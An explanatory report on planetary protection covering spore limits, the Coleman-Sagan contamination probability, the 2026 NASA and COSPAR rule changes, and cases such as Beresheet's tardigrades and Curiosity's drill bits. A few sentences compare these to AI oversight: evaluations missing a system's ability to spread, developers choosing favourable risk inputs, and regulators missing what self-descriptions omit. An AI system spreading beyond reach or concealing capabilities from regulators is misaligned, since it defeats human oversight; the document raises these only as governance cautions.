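The spacecraft carried an estimated 373,000 spores, about 25% below the limit of 500,000, according to the mission team's summary in *Planetary Protection Implementation and Verification Approach for the Mars 2020 Mission* (Cowing, 2023). The landed hardware carried an estimated 38,600, or 87% below its limit of 300,000. These estimates may be too high, because the team added one spore to any group of samples in which it had found none. Cooper and colleagues recommend a better statistical method, since the added spore affects small groups most.

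Curiosity's landed hardware carried 56,400 spores, an average of 22 per square metre, according to *Stratosphere Conditions Inactivate Bacterial Endospores from a Mars Spacecraft Assembly Facility*, which implies a surface of roughly 2,600 square metres. On a spacecraft that large, an average of 300 per square metre would add up to 780,000 spores, far above the limit for the whole surface. The total is therefore the stricter rule for big landers, and one of this size has to average below about 117 spores per square metre.

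### What the count misses

The spore count leaves out most of the microbes on a spacecraft. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich cite an estimate that the standard test detects fewer than 0.1% of them. Some die in the heat shock, and others cannot grow on the jelly, need more than 72 hours, or live only without oxygen. *Shock-Impacts and Vibrational g-Forces Can Dislodge Bacillus spp. Spores from Spacecraft Surfaces* cites model estimates that the total number of microbes is up to a thousand times the spore limits. That would mean as many as 500 million on a lander with a limit of 500,000 spores. Conditions during the flight to Mars probably kill between 90% and 99.9% of the microbes, which could still leave hundreds of thousands alive.

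The count is still useful. A surface with few spores has usually been cleaned carefully, which removes other microbes too, and teams can compare results across missions and decades. But the test selects for organisms that survive heat and then grow quickly in warm, nutrient-rich conditions. An organism that could grow on Mars would need to cope with cold, salt and very little food, and it might never form a colony on the plate. Tests of AI systems can have the same weakness if they don't measure the skill that would let a system spread.

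The count can also miss bacteria that lie dormant without forming spores. Microbiologists described one such species, *Tersicoccus phoenicis*, in 2013, after finding it in spacecraft cleanrooms in Florida and French Guiana. In 2025 Tirumalai and colleagues at the University of Houston reported that it stops growing on plates when starved and dried, which means standard culture would miss it. They revived the dormant cells with a protein from another bacterium.

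The same year, Schultz and colleagues described 26 new species of bacteria that NASA had collected in 2007 from the cleanrooms used for its Phoenix lander. Their genomes included genes linked to DNA repair and stress resistance. Such genes may help a microbe survive cleaning, but they do not show that it could grow on Mars.

ESA wants to rely more on DNA, which can reveal species that nobody has cultured. In a set of slides, ESA (2026) estimates that 97% of the methods now in use depend on culturing, and proposes to cut this to 50% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. DNA methods have their own problems:

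- Spacecraft are so clean that a sample often contains too little DNA to analyse, and traces of DNA in the laboratory's own chemicals can distort the result.
- DNA from a dead cell looks the same as DNA from a living one. A dye can block the DNA of cells with damaged membranes, but salt interferes with it, so it fails for salt-loving bacteria. Those are among the species most relevant to Martian brines.

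For now, ESA uses only the spore test to certify that a lander meets the limits. A DNA survey could show which species are present and whether they have genes for surviving the journey, but a regulator would still need to decide how many of each to allow.

### What it costs

*Testing the hypothesis* (Sinibaldi, 2026) examined ESA's missions and found that planetary protection made up to or around 5% of the total cost of Mars landers, and well below 1% for JUICE. More than half of the Mars lander spending went on facilities and on developing new methods, which later missions can sometimes reuse. The critics in the "overprotection" dispute thought that these procedures could double the cost of a mission to find life.

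Facilities for the British-led Beagle 2 lander may have taken 10–15% of its budget, because Europe had never built an assembly site this clean for a Mars lander. The cleanroom was too small to be reused for the later ExoMars rover, Rosalind Franklin, and its owners closed it. The rover has since needed about 12,205 tests and a planetary protection staff of around nine engineers and five laboratory technicians.

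The 5% figure deserves some caution. Sinibaldi works on planetary protection at ESA, and the agency's contracts prevented him from publishing the actual sums, so outsiders cannot check the calculation. The instruments would have needed some of the cleaning anyway, so it is hard to say which budget should bear the cost. Unlike Viking, none of the three landers in the study needed to be sterilised as a whole. The study is good evidence that the ordinary limits are affordable, but it does not show what it would cost to send a fully sterilised rover into a special region.

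### Crews and engineered microbes

Astronauts cannot be sterilised because they depend on the microbes in their bodies. COSPAR accepts that nobody can specify in advance every microbe a crew will carry, so its guidelines for crewed Mars missions rely more on monitoring and on keeping people away from sensitive places. The first priority is to protect Earth on the return journey. Under the guidelines, robots should examine any unfamiliar site before astronauts enter it. One crew member should be primarily responsible for planetary protection, and the crew needs a way to quarantine anyone who may have touched Martian life.

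The guidelines for crewed missions to Mars contain no equivalent of the spore limits. Spry (2024), in *Planetary protection knowledge gap closure enabling crewed missions to Mars*, judges the guidelines insufficient to guide engineering design and mission operations. One reason is that scientists do not know enough about how contamination from a crewed base would behave on Mars. An engineer designing an airlock, for example, has no agreed figure for how many microbes it may leak.

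Some planners also want to take microbes to Mars on purpose, to make plastics, fuel or food from local materials. In September 2026, the American company Pioneer Labs proposed a way to approve them. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (Pedersen, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) calls it PRIM, for "Propagation Restricted, Inert on Mars". A mission could carry a known microbe, up to a calculated maximum number, if laboratory tests showed that it could not multiply on Mars. Pioneer Labs engineers such microbes, so it would benefit if regulators adopted the proposal.

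The proposal assumes the worst accident, in which a tank breaks and all its contents reach the ground. The chance of contamination is then roughly the number of cells multiplied by the chance that a given cell can grow. With a trillion cells, keeping the chance of contamination within the limit of 1 in 10,000 requires a chance per cell of no more than 10⁻¹⁶. Testing that directly would take far more cells than a laboratory can handle, so Pedersen and colleagues ran separate tests and multiplied the results.

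The researchers tested two strains of bacteria that they had adapted to grow in simulated Martian nutrients. In one test, the bacteria spent 69 days at 30°C with no source of carbon. In another, they spent 56 days in a glycerol solution with a water activity of 0.685. The researchers saw no growth in either. When none of N cells grows, the chance of growth per cell is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For the first strain, this gave limits of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ without food and 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ without enough available water. Multiplying these limits gives 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴. By that figure, a mission could safely spill 560,000 litres of dense culture.

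Nearly all of that margin comes from the multiplication, which is valid only if the two conditions stop growth independently. Pedersen and colleagues cite studies in which combined stresses were at least as harmful to microbes as the separate results would predict. But without the multiplication, the better of the two tests would allow less than a hundredth of a millilitre of the same culture.

The starvation test could also have missed an unusual cell that kept dividing. After 69 days, more than half of the first strain's cells were still alive, about 70 billion in a flask. One cell dividing every three days would have produced only about eight million descendants by then, too few to notice. The low-water test is more convincing because the researchers cultured everything that remained and found no survivors.

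Even a perfect result would address only growth, not the risk of a false detection of life. Pedersen and colleagues present PRIM as a supplement to the existing limits and ask other specialists to examine the tests. They also accept that the method may not work for human gut and skin microbes, which do not form a fixed set of species and include some that laboratories cannot culture.

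## The permitted probability of contamination

COSPAR's spore limits for Mars landers grew out of an older kind of standard, a cap on the estimated chance that a mission places a living Earth organism where it could multiply. This chance is called the probability of contamination. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman devised the usual method of estimating it. *Coleman-Sagan Equation* (Conley, 2022) traces the method to their 1965 article, but a COSPAR study group had already used it, with slightly different numbers, to draw up the first limits in Florence in May 1964.

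Sagan and Coleman started from a scientific aim. They wanted to be 99.9% confident that researchers could carry out many biological experiments on Mars before contamination became a serious risk. They called the other figures in their calculation tentative and invited readers to substitute their own.

### Multiplying the chances

A mission team takes the number of organisms on the spacecraft at launch and multiplies it by the chance of passing each later stage:

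E = organisms at launch × chance of surviving the cruise × chance of surviving arrival × chance of reaching a habitable place × chance of growing there

Suppose a lander leaves Earth with 300,000 spores. One in ten survives the cruise, and one in 100 of those survives the landing. One in 100,000 of the survivors reaches somewhere damp and warm enough, and one in 100 of those grows. With these invented figures,

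E = 300,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.00003

The mission meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, or 0.0001, because E is about a third of that. If any one of the five numbers were ten times larger, E would be 0.0003 and the mission would fail.

E is an expected number, the average number of organisms that would start growing per mission if the same mission flew many times. The probability of contamination cannot be higher than E, because every mission that contaminates Mars adds at least one organism to the total. If each organism's fate is independent of the others', the probability that at least one grows is 1 − e^(−E), which is almost equal to E when E is very small. For E = 0.00003, the two differ by about one part in 70,000. For E = 3, the probability is 95%, so a large E cannot be used as a probability.

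Organisms on the same spacecraft often end up in the same conditions. In the example, about 300 spores survive the landing. Suppose one landing in 100,000 puts all 300 into damp soil and the other landings put none there. Contamination then happens in about one landing in 100,000, which is a third of E, so the shortcut errs on the safe side.

The estimate can also be too low. Each factor has to describe the organisms that survived the earlier stages, and spores that survive months in space are probably tougher than average. A team that bases its survival rate for landing on ordinary laboratory spores may therefore underestimate it.

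Teams have divided the path to contamination into different steps. *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework* (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026) gives the formula for Viking, which multiplies the number of organisms before sterilisation by the chances of surviving sterilisation, being released from the spacecraft and growing, then adds up the results for different groups of organisms. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* extended NASA's method by distinguishing several ways microbes might leave a lander, with a separate chance of growth for each. The result for Viking was 6 in a million per lander, well within the limit of 1 in 10,000.

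According to the National Academies Press, a limit of 1 in 10,000 means that fewer than one mission in 10,000 will deliver a living microbe able to grow at its destination. The risk accumulates, so a hundred missions that each just met the limit would together have about a 1% chance of causing at least one contamination. At the time of the Viking missions, the authorities divided an acceptable total risk for Mars among the United States, the Soviet Union and other nations, and each Viking spacecraft received a fraction of the American share. COSPAR's current policy does not divide a total risk this way.

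### The thresholds in the 2026 policy

COSPAR sets different limits for different events:

| Event | Highest probability | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination of a planetary body, where no other figure applies | 1 in 1,000 | Period of biological exploration |
| A living Earth organism reaches a place warmer than −28 °C on an icy world | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years |
| Any part of an orbiter or flyby craft hits Mars | 1 in 100 | First 20 years after launch |
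| Any part of an orbiter or flyby craft hits Mars | 5 in 100 | 20 to 50 years after launch |
| Any part of the launch vehicle hits Mars | 1 in 10,000 | 50 years after launch |

For icy worlds, the team must estimate the number of organisms at launch and their survival during the cruise, near the destination and on impact. It must also consider whether they could survive and multiply before, during and after they move beneath the surface. COSPAR asks for conservative values wherever the science is poor. If a lander will travel or drill into a region warmer than the limit, the whole landed system must meet the 1 in 10,000 requirement, and the calculation must include the chance that cleaned parts pick up microbes again on the way.

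The limits for Mars orbiters are looser because they apply only to the probability of a crash. Most crashes would not lead to microbial growth, so a 1 in 100 chance of impact can correspond to a far smaller chance of contamination. The same limits apply to a spacecraft that flies past Mars on its way elsewhere. The launch vehicle has a much stricter impact limit. Mission planners usually meet it by aiming slightly away from the planet at first and having the spacecraft correct its course after it separates from the last rocket stage.

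An orbiter does not have to meet the impact limits if it meets the spore limits for an ordinary lander. NASA chose this route for MAVEN, an orbiter that studied the Martian atmosphere. Benardini, Lalime and colleagues (2026), in *NASA Office of Planetary Protection Update and Status*, report that controllers lost contact with it on 6 December 2025. Without contact, controllers cannot steer MAVEN away from a crash, but its compliance depended on how clean it was at launch, not on whether it stayed under control.

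None of these figures follows from science alone, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Steg and Cornell, in *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, compared the harm from contamination with the harm from failing to collect data, and argued that the early requirements might be too strict. Their approach takes into account experiments delayed or cancelled because of protection, which a limit on contamination alone leaves out.

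### The 2012 objection

In 2000, the National Academies recommended the Sagan–Coleman calculation for missions to Europa. According to the National Academies Press, a mission whose result exceeded 1 in 10,000 would need extra precautions or a new plan. *NRC Recommends New Method of Determining Planetary Protection Threat to Icy Bodies* reports that NASA later asked for a review because scientists had learned much more about the outer solar system. In 2012, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, advised NASA to stop using the calculation for icy worlds, arguing that many of the factors were too poorly known to multiply.

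Suppose scientists think the invented lander's chance of reaching a habitable place is equally likely to be 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. With the middle figure, E is 0.00003 and the mission passes. But the average of the three is about 1 in 3,000, which raises E to 0.001, ten times the limit. A team that reports only its middle estimate can therefore pass even when the average puts E over the limit. The early estimates of growth on Mars varied far more widely than these.

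The committee proposed seven yes-or-no questions instead. In shortened form, they are whether current data show that:

- the destination lacks liquid water;
- it lacks a chemical element that Earth life needs;
- its physical conditions are beyond anything Earth life can tolerate;
- it has no accessible source of chemical energy;
- the spacecraft has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a habitable environment within 1,000 years;
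- a lack of complex nutrients would keep damaged, dried-out microbes from recovering;
- heating the spacecraft at 60 °C for five hours would kill every kind of organism that could grow there.

With a single "yes", the mission would need only routine cleaning and monitoring. If every answer was "no", the team would have to heat the whole spacecraft, much as NASA heated Viking.

The questions require at least one barrier that is strong enough on its own. Multiplying probabilities, by contrast, can make several doubtful barriers look strong together, even if they would all fail for the same reason. Scientists still have to use judgement to agree on how much evidence justifies a "yes". One of the seven questions is itself a probability limit, and the team would need a model to answer it.

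COSPAR kept the practice of multiplying probabilities. Its first test for icy worlds is close to the committee's question about reaching a habitable environment, but a mission that fails it can still comply by including estimates of microbial survival in the calculation.

### Event trees and assurance cases

More recently, engineers have kept the probabilities but tried to show the reasoning behind them. A probabilistic risk assessment begins with an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. For a Mars lander, one branch might be a normal landing and another a crash that breaks the spacecraft open. Engineers estimate the probability of each branch, often with a separate model, and add up the probabilities of the paths that end in contamination. They can also repeat the calculation many times with different plausible values to see how much the result changes.

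An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets its requirement. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. For example, the claim that few spores survive heating might depend on temperature records from the oven and tests with hardy bacteria. A reviewer can then challenge one step without working through the whole calculation.

COSPAR's current policy allows both methods. NASA included probabilistic risk assessment in its new planetary protection handbook. According to NASA, the handbook took effect in January 2025 and was the first major update since 2010. Benardini and colleagues describe the steps for a mission team, using NASA's Europa Clipper mission as an example. The team defines success and plans the model, draws the event tree, writes the equation, models the most important events, checks those models and then prepares the assurance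 case.

For icy worlds, NASA also divides responsibility for estimating the factors. The mission team estimates those it can control, such as the spacecraft's reliability, its route and the number of microbes on board. NASA's science community estimates those that depend on the destination, such as how ice moves and whether microbes could survive in it. This makes it harder for a team that is struggling to meet the limit to choose a lower estimate of the chance that microbes would grow.

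NASA is interested in applying such methods to Mars partly because of the size of future missions. Its planetary protection office told COSPAR's Panel in January 2026 that the existing rules were not sufficient for robotic spacecraft with more than 1,500 square metres of surface, for crews, or for missions that process local materials. For crews, the office had not yet settled a permitted probability or any of the guidelines that depend on it. The office planned to combine models of the Martian environment, microbes and hardware, and questioned whether 50 years from launch was still the right period.

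In 2021, the National Academies had already seen an opportunity for a more nuanced and "in some cases, more permissive" approach to Mars. NASA had asked them where on Mars it could land robots under less strict cleanliness rules. *Considerations for Reducing Bioburden Requirements* based its answer on whether Earth microbes could arrive, survive, multiply and travel away from the landing site. It left missions looking for living organisms under tighter controls.

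### The changes of autumn 2026

On 28 August 2026, NASA (2026) invited outside specialists to join its Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) team. It asked them to update the assumptions behind the rules with more than 60 years of data about the Martian atmosphere and surface. They would reassess the chances of release, survival and growth, and examine how well the cleaning practices inherited from Viking worked. The study covered future orbiters and Category IVa landers, which do not look for living organisms. NASA planned to run it from September to November and promised to publish the final report.

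NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman issued a directive without waiting for the results. Cowing (2026) published the text on 29 September in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*. Isaacman ordered an immediate return to a baseline limit of 1 in 10,000 per mission, and a move from detailed spore rules to contamination models that account for how microbes leave a spacecraft, travel and survive, and for the spacecraft's reliability. Missions actively searching for life in their target regions would keep their existing requirements.

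The directive also gave NASA's planetary protection officer until December 2026 to recommend changes for every solar system body the agency explores. NASA would consult COSPAR and other partners "without presuming commitments or timelines". Isaacman presented the change as a way to explore faster and prepare for human missions.

The 1964 limit was much stricter than the directive's, although Isaacman called the new limit a return to the original. The 1964 limit applied to the chance of carrying even one living organism on board, while the directive limits the chance of exposing another world to organisms that could survive and multiply there. Steg and Cornell also describe the early standard as covering a single organism, although they put the figure at 1 in 1,000. The hypothetical lander with 300,000 spores passes the new test but would certainly have failed the old one.

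Isaacman also wrote that NASA's objective was to "further reduce this threshold". Taken literally, that means a limit stricter than 1 in 10,000, but he argues for lighter requirements in most of the directive. The December recommendations will need to settle whether he meant a stricter or a looser limit.

COSPAR's Panel endorsed its own change for Mars on the same day, 29 September, after a year of consultation. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Under the proposal, a mission could use a probabilistic risk assessment to show that its chance of contaminating Mars over the 50-year period is no more than 1 in 10,000. The spore limits would remain as an alternative. The proposal now goes to the COSPAR Bureau for approval.

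The two decisions use the same number but treat spore counts differently. COSPAR would let a team choose between counting and modelling, while Isaacman wants modelling to replace counting for many missions. COSPAR also kept the 50-year period, which Isaacman described as a product of an era when people expected astronauts to reach Mars much sooner.

M-FORCE met in Cleveland in October. *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) lists eight outside members, including specialists in microbes and the Martian environment and a law professor. One of the eight co-founded Pioneer Labs, the company behind PRIM, which would benefit from rules that accept modelled risk. Eight NASA scientists and engineers formed a steering committee.

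NASA said the team would give its findings to the Administrator within weeks and that it would release them once approved. NASA does not appear to have published any by early December 2026. Isaacman had therefore chosen the 1 in 10,000 baseline before the team finished examining the figures missions would use to meet it.

### How far spores travel from a lander

In a study published in the *International Journal of Astrobiology* in November 2026, researchers modelled a landing that throws 100 living spores to a height of 100 metres, after which the spores settle on the ground. The researchers calculated the chance that a later sample covering about two square centimetres would contain one of the spores. Cowing (2026) gives the main results in *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface*.

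| Wind | Distance from the landing | Chance of finding a spore in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within 10 metres | Up to about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 20 metres | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 metre per second | 500 metres | 1 in 20 million |
| 10 metres per second | 7,000 metres | About 1 in a billion or less |

A rover that drove at right angles to the spores' drift would have no chance of collecting one, unless vibrations from its arm shook more loose. The researchers concluded that dispersed spores pose a very low risk of a false detection of life.

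They cautiously assumed that every spore stays alive until a rover collects it. Their figure of 100 released spores is less certain. Perseverance's landed hardware carried an estimated 38,600 spores, so 100 would be about one in 390. If a landing released 10,000, every probability in the table would be roughly a hundred times higher. At 500 metres the probability would still be only about 5 in a million, but a sample taken close to the lander could easily be contaminated.

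The model also covers only the moment of landing, but wind-driven sand can knock spores off a spacecraft for years afterwards. *Aeolian Biodispersal of Terrestrial Microorganisms on Mars Through Saltation Bombardment of Spacecraft* (Fenton, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly sand grains fired at aluminium surfaces removed bacterial spores, and described the extent to which the Martian atmosphere strips microbes from spacecraft as "a major unknown".

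The study provides useful evidence about false detections but much less about growth. Wind spreads the spores thinly, which makes any one sample less likely to contain one, but all 100 are still on the ground. A colony could start from a single spore in a damp place that no rover visits. To estimate that risk, a team would need to know how much habitable ground lies downwind, and COSPAR's Panel has no confirmed map of it.

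### A count or a model

A standard based on counts is easier to check because a second laboratory can swab the same hardware before launch, grow the samples under the same conditions and compare the number of colonies. Engineers can only calculate whether hardware meets the strictest limit, but reviewers can still inspect the oven records and repeat the laboratory tests.

Reviewers can check a contamination model's arithmetic and the data on the spacecraft's reliability, but they have no observations against which to test the model's estimate of the chance that an Earth microbe would grow on Mars. Nobody has watched one grow there or measured how often one would fail to. Even a thousand successful landings with no visible contamination would not establish that chance, because nobody would be looking at most of the ground.

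The probability calculation is also easier to skew than a spore count. A team would have to sample dishonestly or discard nine colonies out of ten to hide a tenfold excess of spores, but it may be able to remove a tenfold excess from the calculated probability by choosing a different value from the published range for one factor. It can do this in good faith, because each choice can look reasonable on its own. In 1967, Sagan and colleagues answered critics who thought the chances of release and growth were both negligible and wanted COSPAR to abandon its standards. If both factors are close to zero, the number of microbes on board hardly affects the result. A limit on the chance that an AI system will spread beyond reach would have the same weakness if developers could choose the values of the least certain factors themselves.

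The spore limits also depend on a model, since they rest on earlier judgements about microbial growth on Mars. Scientists made those judgements in advance for all landers, so a team that is late and over budget cannot revise them for its own mission. But the same limit applies to a lander bound for a dry plain and one whose crash could scatter spores near ice, although the risks are very different. A team that models its own mission can account for the landing site and spend money on the precautions that reduce the risk most.

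NASA could keep much of this benefit while limiting how far teams can adjust their assumptions. If the M-FORCE report gives fixed, conservative values for release, survival and growth, and NASA requires every team to use them, teams would have to compete on better hardware and safer routes. Independent reviewers would need the full model as well as its result, and each team should have to show that its mission still passes when the least certain factors are set to the pessimistic end of their ranges.

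Under COSPAR's proposal for two routes, a mission could pass using either the spore count or the model, so it would have to change only if it failed both. The easier test for each mission will become its actual limit unless COSPAR requires teams to choose a route early and publish the result of any calculation they abandon.

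## Known and suspected contamination cases

Nobody has confirmed that Earth life is growing on another world, but spacecraft have certainly carried living organisms to the Moon and Mars. In several cases a precaution against this failed, though the failure was seldom in the cleaning.

| Case | What failed | Did Earth life reach another world? |
|---|---|---|
| Beresheet, 2019 | Undeclared cargo | Yes, dried animals reached the Moon, but probably none can revive there |
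| Curiosity's drill bits, 2011 | Late departure from procedure | The rover carried spores to Mars, but nobody has shown that any were on the bits |
| Mars 2 and Mars 3, 1971 | Missing records | Unknown |
| Surveyor 3's camera, 1967–70 | Ambiguous test | The bacteria found in it probably came from a laboratory on Earth |
| Ryugu sample, 2020s | Ambiguous signs of life | No, the microbes grew on the sample after it reached Earth |

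### Undeclared cargo: the animals on Beresheet

Beresheet was a Moon lander built by Israel Aerospace Industries and operated by the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL. It launched from the United States on a SpaceX rocket on 22 February 2019 and crashed in the Moon's Sea of Serenity on 11 April. It carried the Lunar Library, a DVD-sized package containing a 30-million-page archive of human history. The package came from the Arch Mission Foundation, which wants to store backups of human culture and Earth's biology in space.

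SpaceIL knew about the archive but not about the thousands of tardigrades in the package, animals about a millimetre long that can dry out and lie dormant for years. The foundation sealed some in resin, along with human, plant and microbial cells, and stuck others to tape. According to TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload*, the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, had planned to send living things on a later mission but changed his mind a few weeks before he was due to deliver the archive. "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing," he told Mashable, explaining that space agencies dislike last-minute changes.

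Spivack revealed the secret to the magazine Wired that August. No inspection had found the animals, and the evidence that they were on board is still mainly his own account.

What happened to them is less clear. Spivack's advisers studied pictures of the crash site from a NASA orbiter, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that the library was probably thrown clear of the wreck. Traspas and Burchell, in *Tardigrade Survival Limits in High-Speed Impacts* (2021), later fired tardigrades from a gun to test whether they could survive such an impact. Some survived impacts at up to 0.9 kilometres per second, which produced a shock pressure of 1.14 gigapascals, about 11,000 times air pressure at sea level. Faster impacts left only fragments of the animals.

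These results do not settle whether the Beresheet animals survived. Shock pressure depends on the colliding materials as well as the speed, and nobody knows what pressure the library's contents experienced. Resin and metal may have spread the force of the impact, or the package may have hit something hard.

Any surviving tardigrades are very unlikely to become active. Nicol Caplin, an astrobiologist at the European Space Agency, explains in *Anything to declare?* (2019) that dried tardigrades need water to revive, and that on the Moon they would then face harsh ultraviolet light and have nothing to eat. In 2007, researchers sent dried tardigrades into orbit for 12 days. The animals coped well with the vacuum, but only three survived both the vacuum and the full range of solar ultraviolet, and all three died within a week. Spivack said that his tardigrades could not reproduce on the Moon.

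The flight probably broke no cleanliness limit, because COSPAR had none for the Moon. It classed the Moon as a Category II destination and required only documentation. Caplin concluded that adding the tardigrades did not directly breach those rules.

The failure was that nobody told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the animals. SpaceIL had applied to the agency for a payload review in February 2018 and received its determination that July. The FAA had made COSPAR's guidelines part of this review, according to The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 1)*, so the decision on the animals belonged to the FAA, in consultation with NASA. The foundation made that decision itself, although an official might well have approved the cargo if asked.

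The FAA's review could easily have missed the tardigrades even if nobody had deliberately concealed them. Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here* lists the information the FAA requested, including the payload's size, owner, orbit, hazardous materials and planned operations. The FAA did not ask whether the payload contained anything alive. It relied on SpaceIL's description of the payload, and SpaceIL relied on its supplier's.

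The same trick would be far more serious on a Mars mission because, as Caplin points out, a few tardigrades on a rover's drill could lead scientists to announce that they had found life on Mars. The standard spore test would miss the tardigrades because animals do not form colonies on a plate. A regulator that relied on AI developers to describe their own systems would similarly miss whatever those descriptions left out.

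A company can also ignore a regulator that knows its plans. In 2018, the American start-up Swarm Technologies launched four small satellites from India after the US Federal Communications Commission had denied it a licence for fear they would be too small to track. The commission fined Swarm $900,000. A few weeks later, the company raised $25 million in a funding round that, according to The Space Review, depended on the satellites being in orbit.

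### Late departure from procedure: Curiosity's drill bits

NASA planned to send its Curiosity rover to Mars with three sterile drill bits in a sealed box. The rover would open the box after landing and fit the bits to its drill as needed. About six months before the launch on 26 November 2011, engineers opened the box and mounted one bit. They feared that a rough landing might damage the loading mechanism and leave the rover unable to drill. Staff also tested all three bits for organic contamination, which was another change to the agreed plan.

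NASA's procedures required the rover team to involve Conley, the planetary protection officer, before opening the box of drill bits. They did not, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *If the Mars rover finds water, it could be H2 ... uh oh!* (2012), she found out too late to have the bits sterilised again. The public learned of the lapse from Scientific American's *NASA's Mars Rover Curiosity Had Planetary Protection Slipup*, published while the rover was on its way to Mars.

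The original plan would have let Curiosity explore ground with ice or water, so every part that touched the surface had to be sterile, including the six wheels. On 1 November, less than four weeks before launch, Conley had the mission reclassified. Curiosity could now touch the surface only where there was no ice or water. This restriction mattered little at first because scientists expected the landing site, Gale Crater, to be dry. But if the rover had found ice, it would probably have had to study the ice from a distance or turn back.

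Conley criticised the engineers for opening the box without telling her, but she said in WKNO's *Mars Rover May Be Contaminated with Earth Microbes* (2012) that Curiosity had not violated any planetary protection requirement. The engineers had departed from the mission's plan, and NASA then changed the mission's category so that the rover met the rules. Anyone who judged the system by its number of violations would therefore miss this case.

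There is no direct evidence that the bits carried microbes, and the engineers had opened the box in a nearly sterile room. The rest of the spacecraft certainly carried some. NASA's *Planetary Protection for Mars Science Laboratory* (2012) gives a final count of 278,000 spores for everything that flew, well under the limit. The engineers may have made the right choice, since a rover that could not drill would have been a poor use of $2.5 billion. But they based it on the risk to their own mission and did not involve the official responsible for assessing the risk to Mars.

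Apollo's quarantine shows how schedules can put pressure on a precaution meant to protect Earth. NASA planned to bring lunar samples home in airtight containers and study them in a special laboratory, but according to Meltzer, officials signed the laboratory's final certification less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down. The containers could not hold all the lunar material, and the Apollo 12 crew brought so much dust into their cabin that one of them compared the two who had walked on the Moon to coal miners. The Apollo 11 crew left their capsule at sea and flew by helicopter, in isolation suits, to a sealed quarantine unit on the recovery ship. Anything alive in the cabin air could have escaped when the hatch opened. No harm followed, but the Moon turned out to have no life, so the outcome doesn't show that the quarantine would have contained any.

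### Missing records: the early Soviet landers

The Soviet Union launched Mars 2 and Mars 3 in May 1971, each with an orbiter and a lander. The Mars 2 lander crashed on 27 November after its parachute failed to open. Mars 3 made the first soft landing on the planet on 2 December, but contact ended after about 14 seconds, according to Astronomy's *Dec. 2, 1971* (2025).

The sterilisation of these landers is poorly documented. Soviet scientists helped to set COSPAR's first numerical limits in 1964. When COSPAR later divided the permitted risk among nations, the Soviet Union received 4.4 in 10,000, the same as the United States. To check how much of that share the Soviet Union used, an outsider would need to know how many microbes the landers carried, how engineers sterilised the landers and how well the sterilisation worked.

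In 2006, the National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars* described how engineers had cleaned several Western landers, including Viking, Pathfinder and Beagle 2, and the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. It gives Pathfinder's final count as about 29,000 spores. It includes no Soviet lander, but that omission proves little by itself, because an American committee would have found it easier to question American and British engineers.

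The crash of Mars 2 may have scattered whatever was inside the lander, and nobody can now say with confidence how much of that was alive. V. G. Perminov, one of the Soviet designers, describes the rush to reach Mars before the United States in a memoir published by NASA, but the team could still have sterilised the lander properly despite the hurry.

In 1999, NASA also lost Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and the Deep Space 2 probes, and Meltzer counts these losses as possible contamination of Mars. An independent review blamed tight budgets and fixed launch dates for excessive risk, and found a "willingness to cut corners". But NASA kept records of how it had prepared these spacecraft, so reviewers can estimate what may have reached the ground.

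### Ambiguous tests: Surveyor 3 and Ryugu

In November 1969, the Apollo 12 astronauts Pete Conrad and Alan Bean removed the television camera from Surveyor 3, a robotic lander that had been on the Moon since April 1967, and brought it back to Earth. Laboratory staff sampled the camera the following January and found living *Streptococcus mitis*, a common human bacterium. If the bacteria had been in the camera since before launch, they had survived 31 months on the Moon.

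Surveyor 3 could easily have left Earth with live microbes. NASA had heated the components of Rangers 3, 4 and 5, its earlier Moon probes, at 125°C for 24 hours, and all three missions failed in 1962. The National Academies report that a board of inquiry found problems with quality control and advised NASA to abandon heat sterilisation. NASA did not use it on the remaining Rangers or on the Surveyors.

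The laboratory took 33 samples from 11 places in the camera, and only one grew bacteria. It was a scrap of insulating foam from between two metal plates. Staff had to reach it with long, curved forceps, so it seemed well protected from stray germs. That protection was the best argument that the bacteria had made the round trip.

Rummel, Allton and Morrison (2023) re-examined the case in *A Microbe on the Moon?*, using 16-millimetre films of the sampling. The films show staff in short-sleeved scrubs with bare arms. Shortly before the foam was sampled, a worker leaned into the airflow cabinet and looked closely at the far side of the camera. Someone then turned the camera round, and staff took the foam from the side the worker had just examined. His breath could have carried the bacteria there.

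Other evidence favours contamination on Earth. Routine tests had found *S. mitis* on the Apollo crew. The species does not form spores, so it would have been poorly equipped for the temperature swings inside the camera, which reached about 70°C. Researchers also found no living microbes in Surveyor's cables. Leonard Jaffe, the Surveyor project scientist, gave a different, second-hand account that also supports contamination on Earth. He said a member of his staff had seen someone lay a sampling tool on a non-sterile bench and then use it. SpaceDaily reports that this happened with the samples that later tested positive.

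The laboratory had sampled a backup camera that never left Earth, but it ran no negative control, a sterile sample put through the same handling to show whether the handling itself adds microbes. That was a serious omission with so many samples. If careless handling contaminated only 3% of them, the chance of at least one false positive among 33 would be

1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 0.63

A slightly careless laboratory should therefore expect about one positive. Rummel and colleagues make a strong case that the contamination happened on Earth, but they cannot prove it. The foam was sampled last, so no later sample can show whether the worker's breath had reached the surfaces around it.

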